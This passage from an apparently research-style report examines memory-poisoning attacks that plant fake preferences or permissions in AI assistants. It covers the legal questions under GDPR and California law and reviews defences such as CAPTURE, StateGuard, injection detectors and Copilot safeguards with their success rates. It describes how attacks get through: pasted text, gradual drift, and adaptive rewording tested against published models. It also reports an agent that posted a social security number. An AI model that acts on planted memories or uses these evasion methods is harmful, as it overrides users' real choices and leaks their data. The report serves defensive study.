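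Article 7 also lets people withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, according to Advisera's *EU GDPR Chapter 2 Article 7*. That protects a company that once had valid consent. If our user never consented, she has nothing to withdraw, and the grocer needs another legal basis for the processing it has already done.

The stored sentence is itself personal data. Article 5 requires controllers to keep such data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase what is wrong, and Article 16 gives people a right to correction. The assistant's maker could defend the entry "A web page claims that the user prefers Fernley's" as an accurate record of what the assistant read. That defence doesn't cover "The user prefers Fernley's", because without the source the entry becomes a false statement about the user.

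Article 25 requires data protection by default, which means a controller should process only the data it needs for each specific purpose unless the user chooses otherwise. It also bars controllers from making personal data available to an indefinite number of people without the user's intervention. The AgentLAB agent that posted a social security number on social media did roughly this. An assistant's maker could argue that a remembered preference counts as the user's intervention, but the argument fails if somebody else supplied the preference.

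### What the EU may change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. One provision, Article 88b, would have replaced cookie banners with an automated signal from the browser, according to PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying*. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026 and removed the signal. The European Parliament had not adopted its position by then, so none of this was law.

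The dispute over Article 88b bears on assistants because a remembered sentence, like a browser setting, is a general choice that software applies to many companies. A Greek e-commerce association argued that general consent through browser settings might not be specific and informed enough for the GDPR, according to newmoney's *Ο GR.EC.A. στηρίζει την ευρωπαϊκή πρωτοβουλία για τη διαγραφή του άρθρου 88b*. Rijo (2026) reports in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* that nineteen groups wanted the provision back and asked for signals that bind each controller separately for each purpose. That would meet much of the objection. But the objection still applies to a remembered sentence such as "gladly shares her location", which identifies neither a controller nor a purpose.

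Another proposed provision, Article 88bis, could make consent less important for AI. Noyb, a privacy group that opposes the provision, says the law would presume that companies using or training AI have an overriding legitimate interest in processing personal data, so they wouldn't need consent, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. People could still object in specific cases. Lewis Silkin describes the change more mildly, as clarifying which legal basis applies. If noyb is right, the maker of an assistant could use much of what is in its memory without proving that users agreed, and users would depend more on their rights to correct data and to object.

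### Opt-out signals in California

In California, by contrast, a business may generally sell an adult's personal information, or share it for targeted advertising, until she opts out. A fake preference would therefore do the most damage there if a business treated it as reversing her opt-out.

A Californian can refuse with an *opt-out preference signal*, which her browser sends automatically to each site she visits. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), a business that sells or shares data must treat the signal as a valid opt-out for that browser and any profile linked to it, and for the person herself if it knows who she is. The regulations also settle what happens when the signal conflicts with something else:

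| What conflicts with the signal | What the business must or may do |
|---|---|
| A setting in her account that allows the business to sell her data | It must process the opt-out, but may tell her about the conflict and ask for her consent |
| A rewards programme that requires her to consent to data sales | It may ask whether she means to leave, and may ignore the signal for that programme if she doesn't confirm |
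| A later visit, logged in, from a device that sends no signal | It must not treat the missing signal as consent |

If a recorded setting can't override the signal, it would be odd for a vaguer sentence in an assistant's memory to do so. Rewards programmes offer less protection, though, because there, unusually, a failure to answer counts against the person who refused. Suppose our user belongs to a grocer's programme and switches on the signal, and the grocer asks whether she wants to leave. An agent that has stored "The user enjoys personalised offers" might dismiss the question, and the grocer could then go on selling the data covered by the programme.

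A consumer who has opted out has to make a clear request to opt back in and then confirm it separately, and a sentence stored in an assistant's memory meets neither requirement. California's statute, in the copy published by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, also lists who can give consent: the consumer, her legal guardian, someone with her power of attorney, or a conservator.

Consent obtained through a *dark pattern*, an interface that substantially undermines a user's choice, doesn't count either. A business that gets agreement this way is "in the position of never having obtained the consumer's consent". Intent matters but doesn't settle the question, and an interface is still a dark pattern if the business knows about its effect and leaves it in place. If a button promises a summary but secretly plants a permission, its owner would find it hard to defend relying on that permission under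 this rule.

The regulations include an example close to our user's case. An app that finds nearby petrol prices can use a customer's location for that purpose without consent, but it can't make her agree to have her location sold to data brokers as part of the same choice. Even if our user really did share her location gladly "to get better results", that would cover the search but not the sale.

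More people will soon be able to send the signal, because California's Opt Me Out Act requires every browser to offer it by 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California’s Opt Me Out Act* (2026). The agency's board also voted on 6 November 2026 to advance amendments to the regulations, with a 45-day comment period to follow, according to Hunton's *CalPrivacy Proposes Amendments to Strengthen Opt-Out Preference Signal Compliance*. The agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026) names Global Privacy Control, an existing signal, as an example and keeps the rule that the signal prevails over a business's own setting. The amendments would also prohibit browser features that interfere with the signal, and could take effect by mid-2027, according to Legal 500's *Proposed CCPA Regulations Advanced By CalPrivacy* (2026). That prohibition might matter for browsers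 whose built-in assistant could switch the signal off because of something in its memory.

### The Dutch ruling on Meta's feeds

Facebook and Instagram let people choose a feed that wasn't based on profiling, such as a chronological one, but switched them back when they reopened the app or moved to another part of it. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights organisation, sued Meta over this in a Dutch court under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms.

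On 2 October 2025 the District Court of Amsterdam found that Meta had violated the Digital Services Act by failing to preserve the user's choice of feed (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*). It held that automatically resetting this choice was a prohibited dark pattern (Kienhuis Legal, *National application of the DSA in dispute against Meta*). In these preliminary proceedings, the court gave Meta two weeks to make the alternative feed easy to reach and the user's choice permanent. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal later gave Meta more time, Bits of Freedom (2025) reported.

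The case resembles one in which a planted sentence replaces "Never share my location" in an assistant's memory. In both, a person makes a choice, doesn't change her mind, and finds the system acting as if she had. But Meta designed the reset itself, it affected everyone who chose the feed without profiling, and Bits of Freedom says Meta profits from the profiled one. A planted sentence comes from an outsider and usually works against the interests of the assistant's maker. The ruling also rests on duties that online platforms owe to users of their feeds, which may not apply to an assistant. The ruling would be most useful against a maker that knew its memory system was overwriting refusals and did nothing.

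### Who answers for a false permission

Responsibility is easiest to assign when whoever planted the preference also receives the data. If Fernley's planted the sentence and then collected our user's postcode, it could hardly claim to believe the user had consented, since it had made up the consent itself.

Now suppose Fernley's planted the sentence, a different company makes the assistant, and a rival grocer with no part in the scheme receives the postcode. Fernley's caused the harm but may never hold the postcode, so laws against deceptive trading or computer misuse might fit its conduct better than the rules on consent. Fernley's may also be hard to identify as the source of the sentence.

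The assistant's maker normally controls the memory, at least in a hosted product such as ChatGPT. It would be responsible for the accuracy and security of what it stores and for its product's defaults. Responsibility is less clear when someone runs an agent such as OpenClaw on her own computer. The developer may then hold none of her data, and the GDPR exempts purely personal activities, so the memory may have no data controller.

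The rival grocer decides how to use the postcode it receives, so it needs its own legal basis. It can't rely on the assistant's memory, which it has never seen and which may not mention the grocer.

Under California's browser law, a browser company that sends a user's opt-out signal is not liable if a website ignores it, according to IAPP's *California governor signs new law requiring in-browser opt-out preference signal*. This protection doesn't obviously cover an assistant that misreports the user's choice to the website.

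A user who finds the false preference in the grocer's records may be able to trace it partway to its origin. The California Privacy Protection Agency says that a business must either name the source of inaccurate information or tell that source to correct it. The grocer would presumably name her assistant. She would then need the assistant's own record of where the preference came from to trace it back to Fernley's.

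### Whether the company can rely on the agent

The grocer has a good argument that it may rely on the click. Its banner was fair, with "Accept" and "Decline" equally easy to choose, and the answer came from our user's browser while she was logged in. She chose the assistant and let it act for her. The grocer can't inspect the assistant's memory, and would invade her privacy if it tried. In contract law, a business can often hold a person to an agreement her agent made, if the agent appeared to have authority to make it. If companies had to check every click with the user, they would add the kind of extra steps that privacy regulators object to.

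The argument is even stronger if the assistant is just a tool. People can consent by clicking a mouse, so they can arguably also consent by telling software to click for them.

But a tool conveys a person's wish only if the person had one. The forged requests in Xing and colleagues' YouTube attack also came from a logged-in visitor's browser, and she had not agreed to them. Apparent authority in contract law usually depends on something the person did to make the agent look authorised. A shopper's choice of an assistant to find lentils is weak evidence that she authorised it to consent to advertising. The GDPR puts the burden of proof on the controller, so if nobody can show whose wish the click expressed, the grocer has not proved consent.

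California's rules are even less favourable to the grocer if she has already opted out. An "authorized agent" must be a person or a business, so the assistant's maker could be one but the assistant itself could not. An agent can submit an opt-out with the consumer's signed permission, and a browser signal can do so without it. These provisions let others pass on a refusal, but the consumer must still request and confirm an opt-in. How businesses should check agents is still in dispute. *Reducing Friction in the Exercise of Privacy Rights* (Anderson and McCulloh, 2026) reports that public comments to the agency were divided on it.

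The reply is therefore more convincing on whether consent exists, though the grocer's argument has more force on blame. A regulator could reasonably treat a company that was deceived more leniently than one that planted the sentence, provided the deceived company stopped using the data once it learned the truth. This is an inference from general rules, because the GDPR's definition of consent and California's conflict rules don't mention assistant memory, and the Dutch court ruled on feeds.

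The grocer has a stronger case if our user told her assistant to deal with banners as it saw fit. In that case she gave the assistant real discretion, and the planted sentence only distorted how it used that discretion. A contract made that way might bind her, but consent given that way probably would not be valid under the GDPR, because an instruction to handle every banner is about as general as the browser settings that the Greek association considered too vague.

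## Checks that try to tell a fake preference from a change of mind

The grocer can't look inside our user's assistant, so only the assistant's maker or the user herself can check what it has stored about her. The check has to reject planted sentences while still letting her change her mind.

Suppose an assistant has stored the name of a user's usual grocer and then reads "I get all my groceries from Fernley's now." Hossain and colleagues list four explanations for a new statement that contradicts an old one. The user may have switched shops, or she may mean only the weeks she is spending at her mother's. She may be joking after Fernley's lost her order, or the sentence may come from an article by Fernley's that she pasted into the chat. Although the words are the same in all four cases, the assistant should replace the old preference in the first, limit the new one to those weeks in the second,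 and leave its memory unchanged in the other two.

Most systems decide in advance whether to treat a new preference as fake or as a real change of mind. Personalisation software usually treats every new statement as real, so anyone who can get text into the conversation can steer the assistant. Security filters usually reject whatever comes from an untrusted source, so they also block some real changes.

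### What timing and source can't settle

An assistant can cheaply record two facts about a new statement: how long ago anything last confirmed the preference it contradicts, and which channel it came through, such as the user's own message, a web page or a tool. Hossain and colleagues proved a limit on any rule that reads only these two. Let a be the share of fakes that the rule accepts and r the share of real changes that it rejects. Against the attacker who imitates real changes best,

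a + r ≥ 1 − δ.

Here δ measures how much real changes and the best imitation still differ in timing and source. For each combination v of the two, let P(v) be the share of real changes that have it and Q(v) the share of the attacker's fakes. Then

δ = ½ Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|,

which is 0 if the fakes match real changes perfectly and 1 if the two never share a combination. Statisticians call this the total variation distance.

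The proof is short. Suppose the rule accepts the combinations in some set A. It then accepts Q(A) of the fakes and rejects 1 − P(A) of the real changes, so

a + r = Q(A) + 1 − P(A) = 1 − [P(A) − Q(A)].

No choice of A can make the bracket larger than δ.

For an example with δ = 0.2, suppose 60% of real changes come from what users type and 40% from documents they share. The attacker gets 40% of his fakes into users' own messages, by having them paste his text, and sends the other 60% through documents. If the timing is the same for both and he can't do any better, then

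δ = ½ (|0.6 − 0.4| + |0.4 − 0.6|) = 0.2,

and the two error rates must add up to at least 0.8. A rule that trusts only users' own messages accepts 40% of the fakes and rejects 40% of the real changes, which is exactly 0.8. A designer who insists on accepting no more than 10% of fakes has to reject at least 70% of real changes. Accepting everything, rejecting everything and tossing a coin all give a total of 1, so in this example timing and source remove only a fifth of the error.

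Hossain and colleagues estimated these quantities on 480 matched pairs of a real change and a fake. The distance was 0.3354, so the rates of accepted fakes and rejected real changes must add up to at least 0.6646. A source filter that trusts only the user's own messages accepted 20.83% of the fakes and rejected 45.63% of the real changes, which matches that minimum. On this data, the filter could not measurably improve without more information. The researchers warn against reading too much into the match, since they estimated the distance for a single attacker and grouped the timings into eight ranges.

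A rule can do better if it uses more than a statement's timing and source. Two statements that match on both may differ in whether the user has gone back and forth on the subject before, or whether anything else she said supports the change. A classifier given the whole conversation history had a balanced accuracy of 83.5% on pairs it had not seen. Its two error rates add up to 0.33, about half the total for the source filter.

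Asking the user also gets around the limit, because her answer is new information. If real changes and fakes are equally common, the best rule in the example that doesn't involve asking her is wrong 40% of the time. If users answer a clarifying question wrongly 8% of the time, as the simulated users did in the experiments, asking is worthwhile as long as the interruption is less bad than a 32% chance of error. Hossain and colleagues assume in their proof that the attacker can't influence the answer. They also admit that the argument is close to circular, because they define a real change partly by what the user confirms.

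### Fading, quarantine and questions

*CAPTURE* uses a small language model to turn each message, page or tool result into a record of the claim, where it applies, how permanent it sounds, how certain it is and where it came from. A second model, the *gate*, then compares this record with the history. It can keep the old preference, add the new one, narrow the old one to a particular setting, replace it, quarantine the new claim or ask the user.

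Stored preferences fade at different speeds. The system multiplies each preference's confidence by

e^(−γt),

where t is the number of days since anything last confirmed it. The rate γ is 0.01 for lasting traits, 0.1 for preferences tied to a project or setting, and 0.5 for passing wishes. A lasting trait therefore takes 69 days to lose half its confidence, a preference tied to a setting takes a week, and a passing wish takes about 33 hours. To replace a lasting trait, the user has to contradict it in two separate sessions or three times in one.

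A quarantined claim stays in the store, but the assistant can't retrieve it. The system deletes it after 14 days unless further evidence supports it, and 58% of the blocked attacks ended this way. The gate asks the user when it rates several actions as about equally likely. The researchers set the threshold to allow at most one question in twelve interactions.

A fake permission such as "The user gladly shares her location" contradicts a refusal already in memory. If the refusal counts as a lasting trait, one planted sentence can't replace it. But the gate could treat the sentence as an exception and narrow the refusal by adding "except when looking for shops", which would be enough for a dishonest grocer to get her location. Narrowing is often the right response to real users, and *CAPTURE* used it in 71% of the cases where a simulated user wanted different things in different settings.

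A fake preference for Fernley's may be harder to stop, because our user has never mentioned the shop and the sentence contradicts nothing in their history. The gate can still quarantine the sentence because of its source.

These remedies also delay real changes. If a user once let the assistant share her location and now says "stop doing that", the stored permission could remain until she repeats herself. An assistant should obey a refusal the first time, so it would need different rules for granting and withdrawing permission. Fading would be dangerous for a memory of an allergy. Its effect is limited here because confidence makes up only a fifth of the score *CAPTURE* uses to choose which memories to retrieve.

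### How well CAPTURE works

Hossain and colleagues tested *CAPTURE* on 480 conversations with 96 simulated users, containing 132 real changes of mind and 192 attacks. An attack counted as successful only if the planted claim changed a later response. They also reran the attacks with an attacker who adapts to the defence, and tested 240 attacks written by twelve outsiders who had not seen the system.

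| Method | Attacks that succeeded | Real changes followed | Attacks that succeeded, adaptive attacker | Attacks that succeeded, written by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the newest statement | 51.6% | 85.7% | Not tested | 50.4% |
| Replace whatever a new statement contradicts | 34.8% | 81.5% | 37.2% | 37.1% |
| Trust only the user's own messages | 20.0% | 74.1% | 22.1% | 26.3% |
| Simpler model trained on the same examples | 15.9% | 82.1% | 27.9% | 22.5% |
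| *CAPTURE* | 11.5% | 83.5% | 24.7% | 18.3% |

*CAPTURE* was better than the source filter on both measures in the first test. It also saved fewer jokes, typos and vague remarks as preferences, 8.9% compared with the filter's 19.6%. But the simpler model achieved most of the improvement, so labelled examples of real and fake changes probably matter more than the elaborate design.

The adaptive attacker writes 32 versions of his sentence, tests them on his own copy of the published model, and sends the one most likely to get through. This more than doubled his success rate against *CAPTURE*, from 11.5% to 24.7%. It hardly affected the source filter, because rewording a sentence doesn't change where it came from. Under this attack, the success rates against *CAPTURE* and the filter differ by 2.6 percentage points, which is too little to be sure that the filter is safer. *CAPTURE* therefore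 offers about the same security as the filter against a well-prepared attacker, and it follows more real changes of mind. A company could make the attacker's testing harder by keeping its model private.

The averages also depend on the mix of attacks. The source filter let through 4.8% of ordinary injections, compared with 7.0% for *CAPTURE*, but it let through 43.6% of attacks in which the user herself pasted the attacker's text, compared with 17.5% for *CAPTURE*. Pasted text made up a third of the attacks in the benchmark. If all other attacks were ordinary injections, the filter would be safer overall only when pasted text made up less than about 8% of attacks. Nobody knows the real share, but a company could estimate it from how its customers use the product.

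Another 21% of the attacks that got past *CAPTURE* repeated a small shift over many turns, which looks much like a person gradually changing her mind. Hossain and colleagues don't claim to have solved this problem.

*CAPTURE* was tested on its creators' own benchmark, so it might have learned the habits of their text generator. To reduce this risk, they wrote the test conversations with a different family of language models from the one used in training, and ran two outside tests. One was *HorizonBench*, built by another team, which follows 360 simulated users for about six months. It contains no attacks, so favouring the newest statement works well, and that method revised preferences correctly 79% of the time, compared with 78% for *CAPTURE* and 57% for the source filter.

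For the other outside test, 40 people used an ordinary assistant for two to three weeks. The researchers then added six attacks to each person's history and replayed it to every system. The attacks succeeded 12% of the time against *CAPTURE* and 15% against the source filter, a gap well within the margin of error. When the gate asked a question, it always got a correct answer, taken from the participant's earlier labels. Real people make mistakes and click through questions, so *CAPTURE* would probably do somewhat worse with them.

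The user would notice the delay, which the paper's detailed measurements put at 2,480 milliseconds per turn. The figure of about 630 milliseconds in its introduction covers only the part that the gate adds. The source filter takes 480 milliseconds. *CAPTURE* asked a question in 7.8% of interactions on the benchmark. About a fifth of these questions were unnecessary, and it failed to ask in 30% of the cases where it should have.

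### Stopping the sentence before it is saved

A company can also tell the assistant not to save anything just because a document says so. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a plain instruction that forbids such memories and a tuned one that a program reworded repeatedly until it resisted more attacks. They also combined one of these instructions with marking, which puts tags around outside text and adds a strict reminder not to form memories from it.

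They tested each defence against their original attack and then against one adapted to the defence. The table gives the share of planted behaviour goals, such as preferences and beliefs, that each model saved with its memory tool. The first figure is for the original attack and the second for the adapted one.

| Model | Plain instruction | Tuned instruction | Marking | Plain instruction and marking |
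|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% / 93.2% | 0.0% / 2.6% | 69.6% / 84.0% | 16.0% / 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% / 90.4% | 1.2% / 15.2% | 4.6% / 4.8% | 1.8% / 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.0% / 6.6% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 86.6% / 98.8% | 6.2% / 64.6% | 4.8% / 3.2% | 3.4% / 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 89.4% / 96.6% | 0.4% / 25.2% | 78.8% / 67.4% | 68.2% / 56.4% |

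The best defence depends on the model. Marking nearly eliminated the attack on Kimi but left DeepSeek saving most of the planted sentences, while the tuned instruction worked better on DeepSeek than on Kimi. The adapted attack sometimes did worse than the original, and an attacker can use whichever works, so the higher of the two figures is the fairer measure. By that measure, every defence failed badly on at least one model. Pulipaka and colleagues did not combine the tuned instruction with marking, though the combination might cover both weaknesses.

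A fake preference for Fernley's is a behaviour goal, so these rates apply to it fairly directly. A fake permission that changes what an agent does is closer to the action goals, which the defences stopped more often in most cases. With the tuned instruction, the adapted attack planted at most 7.0% of action goals on five of the models, but 37.5% on Kimi.

These defences don't interrupt the user. Pulipaka and colleagues also checked that both kinds of instruction left the models able to save a memory when a user directly asks. But assistants save most memories without such a request, so this check covers a small part of ordinary use. An assistant under strict instructions might stop saving things its user mentions in passing. It might also refuse to save a list of foods to avoid from her doctor's letter, even when she wants it to, because the list comes from a document.

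Another option is to scan outside text before the assistant reads it. Pulipaka and colleagues had a language model find and remove the hostile passage, and the best scanner, Gemma-4-26B, scored above 0.96 for locating it. They also trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity while it read clean and poisoned documents. The best classifier for each model ranked a random poisoned document above a random clean one 93% to 99% of the time. This method requires access to the model's internals.

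Those results are probably optimistic for a fake preference, because the attack in that study tells the assistant outright to save something. Dash and colleagues ran four existing detectors for prompt injection on MPBench, which also includes attacks with no explicit command:

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms on harmless text | Caught, attacks with telltale wording | Caught, attacks without it |
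|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |

PromptArmor, the best of these checks, uses a large language model as its guard, but it still missed more than half of the attacks without telltale wording. These attacks include a plausible statement that plants a preference ("our regulars, like you, prefer Fernley's") and a casual remark that the user doesn't mind sharing her location. Training on memory attacks raised PIGuard's detection rate for this group to 46.66%, but its false alarm rate rose to 5.33%. The same approach slightly reduced PromptArmor's overall detection rate.

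When attacks are rare, even a 1% false alarm rate can make most alarms false. If an assistant reads 3,000 documents and three are hostile, PromptArmor would catch about two of them and flag 30 harmless ones. Users soon learn to ignore the warnings. If the software instead removes flagged text without telling users, they may get incomplete summaries.

Dash and colleagues conclude that a check should examine what the assistant is about to save as well as what it reads. A sentence about liking Fernley's looks harmless on a web page but is suspicious as a new memory entry about a user who has never mentioned the shop. They recommend narrow saving rules and a record of each entry's source, though they did not test either as a defence. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) also found few defences designed for memory poisoning.

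### Undoing a change after it is saved

Xu and colleagues, who showed that routine chats can leave an agent with risky new habits, built a check called StateGuard. After each interaction, it compares the agent's memory files with the previous version and sends the changes to another language model for review. If that model flags a change as dangerous, StateGuard restores the old text.

The most effective version has three models vote on whether a change weakens the need for permission, expands the use of tools or lets the agent act with less supervision. It cut the average score on the researchers' scale for harmful changes to 0.14 or less, from between 4.35 and 6.42 depending on the agent's model. It missed 4% to 5% of the risky changes, while a simple filter that looks for unusual wording missed at least 90%. The three-model vote cost less than half a US cent per run.

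It also undid 49% to 61% of the harmless changes. The near-zero harm score doesn't reflect this, since a program that undid every change would score zero. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (2026) describes the general problem that a defence that limits the lasting influence of memories can also weaken the context that makes an agent useful.

StateGuard is well suited to catching fake permissions, because its auditors look for changes like "The user gladly shares her location". They would probably also undo a real permission, such as "don't ask me about cookie banners". A fake liking for Fernley's grants no permission and expands no tool's use, so the auditors might well leave it in place. StateGuard's more general version checks only whether a change could cause future harm, and a preference for a grocer hardly seems harmful.

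Xu and colleagues suggest asking the user about flagged changes instead of undoing them, which could mean a lot of questions. If an agent makes 100 changes to its memory, five of them risky, and StateGuard flags nearly all of those five and 60% of the rest, the user would have to answer about 62 questions, about 57 of them about harmless changes. The real number depends on how often an agent's memory changes, and a product could group the questions. The tests covered gradual drift in ordinary chats and single injections, so they don't show how well StateGuard would work against someone who knows its auditors' instructions.

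Another approach is to judge the writer of an entry instead of its text. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives each agent that writes to a shared memory a trust score, which falls when the agent contradicts earlier entries or writes suspiciously fast. In simulated tests, well-behaved agents ended with scores of about 0.95, and an agent that planted false entries ended with 0.05. The system blocks any agent whose score falls below a threshold, 0.3 by default.

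This score can help when one of several agents is hostile. It is less useful against a fake preference, because the sentence about Fernley's enters memory through the user's own assistant, which has a good record. The score also can't distinguish what the user likes from what she permits. Contradictions lower the score, so an assistant could lose trust because its user keeps changing her mind.

### Limits outside the model

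In June 2026 Microsoft described how it protects memory in its workplace Copilot. Software scans text for prompt injection and removes any it finds before the text reaches memory. Another check, Task Adherence, compares each explicit attempt to save a memory with what the user was trying to do. The organisation's audit log also records when a memory changes. Microsoft gives no figures for how often these measures stop an attack.

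Task Adherence could catch both kinds of fake preference. If our user asks for a summary of an article and Copilot tries to save a liking for Fernley's or a permission to share her location, the save has nothing to do with the summary. But the check also has to allow useful saves that nobody asked for. Fake preferences are even harder to catch when they come from a summary button with a hidden prompt, because saving Fernley's then looks like what the user wanted.

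The log is useful mainly after an attack. Microsoft eventually wants it to link the page Copilot read to the memory it saved and the answers that memory influenced. A company's security team could then trace a planted preference to its source and search for it in the memories Copilot has saved for other employees. Employees would lose some privacy, and someone using an assistant at home has no security team to read the log.

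Microsoft also set out five principles for designing memory. A system should establish intent and source before it saves anything, enforce boundaries outside the model, and treat each retrieval as a risk. It should also give security teams a full history and let users review, edit and delete what it has stored. The retrieval principle is the least common among the defences above, most of which act when a sentence enters memory. A system that followed it would recheck the sentence about Fernley's when the user asks where to buy lentils, and could detect that the sentence is old, came from a web page and has no other support. The same check could require new confirmation before a stored permission takes effect.

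A fixed setting is stricter than any of these checks because it doesn't depend on recognising a fake. If a setting is enforced and the assistant can't change it, a planted permission can't turn it on, though the information may still get out by another route. Settings don't help against a fake liking, since no product has a setting for which grocer someone prefers.

*CAPTURE* offers some evidence that a fixed limit works. It scores each possible answer for safety and discards any above a set level of risk, which nothing in memory can change. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit, the success rate of attacks that set a user's wishes against a safety rule rose from 8.0% to 23.0%. However, the system also followed real changes of mind 4 percentage points more often and refused fewer requests. The test concerned harmful answers, not privacy switches, but a privacy switch is also a setting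 that memory can't change. The user has to find the switch, though, and can't set it to allow deliveries but not advertising unless the developer provided that option.

### Reviewing one's own memories

Our user is the only person who knows whether she likes Fernley's, but she has little reason to search the list for an entry she doesn't know about. The companies still rely on the argument that users can check their own lists. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* quotes the line "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers" from OpenAI's help page, as it stood around February 2026, and objects that few memories begin with a user teaching ChatGPT on purpose.

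A user's list of memories may be short enough to check by reading it. The 80 people whose ChatGPT histories Dash and colleagues studied had about 26 memories each on average, which would take a few minutes to read. "The user prefers to buy groceries from Fernley's" should stand out to a user who has never heard of the shop. A fake permission is easier to overlook, because "gladly shares her location to get better results" sounds like something she might once have agreed to. A planted memory that she trusts a well-known news site would be hard to spot for the same reason.

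Researchers have studied how people manage these lists. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), interviewers asked users whether they had noticed memory updates and what they did about them. *Ghost of the past* (2024) describes a five-day study in which 36 people from one university campus compared a review tool, MemoAnalyzer, with other ways of managing memory. The aim was to prevent leaks of private information. *MemoSync* (2026) is about software developers and a coding agent's memory. Its two comparison versions both let developers change the memory by asking for a revision, and one also let them edit the file directly.

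Recognising a preference that someone else wrote is a different task from noticing an update or preventing a leak. A direct test would add a few fake preferences to people's real lists, with their prior consent to some deception, and ask them to review the lists as they normally would. It would have to count the real memories they deleted as well as the fakes, because someone who deleted everything would catch every fake. It should also test preferences about what people like separately from those about what the assistant is allowed to do.

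The 40 people in Hossain and colleagues' study did something close to such a review. At the end of each session, they labelled every preference the system had extracted as genuine, temporary, limited to one context or incorrect. This suggests that people will review a short list right after a conversation, at least when researchers pay them. It doesn't show how well they review it, because the researchers treated the labels as the correct answers and added the attacks after the labelling.

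Another feature of *CAPTURE* could make review easier. After writing an answer, the system removes each memory it cited, writes the answer again and measures the difference. If the suggestion of Fernley's disappears without the stored liking, the assistant can tell the user that this memory was responsible, so she can correct it when it matters instead of searching a list. The method agreed only moderately with human judgements of which memories an answer needed, scoring 0.718, where 0.5 is chance. It also adds about a second to each turn.

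If the assistant asks before saving a preference, the user still remembers what she was doing. If she has just requested a summary of an article and the assistant asks whether to remember that she prefers a shop called Fernley's, she has a good chance of realising that the idea came from the article. The question has to include the exact sentence and its source, because "Save this preference?" invites an automatic yes. A later review could also help her by showing the source beside each entry. She can judge an entry marked "from a web page, while summarising an article" even if she has forgotten the conversation.
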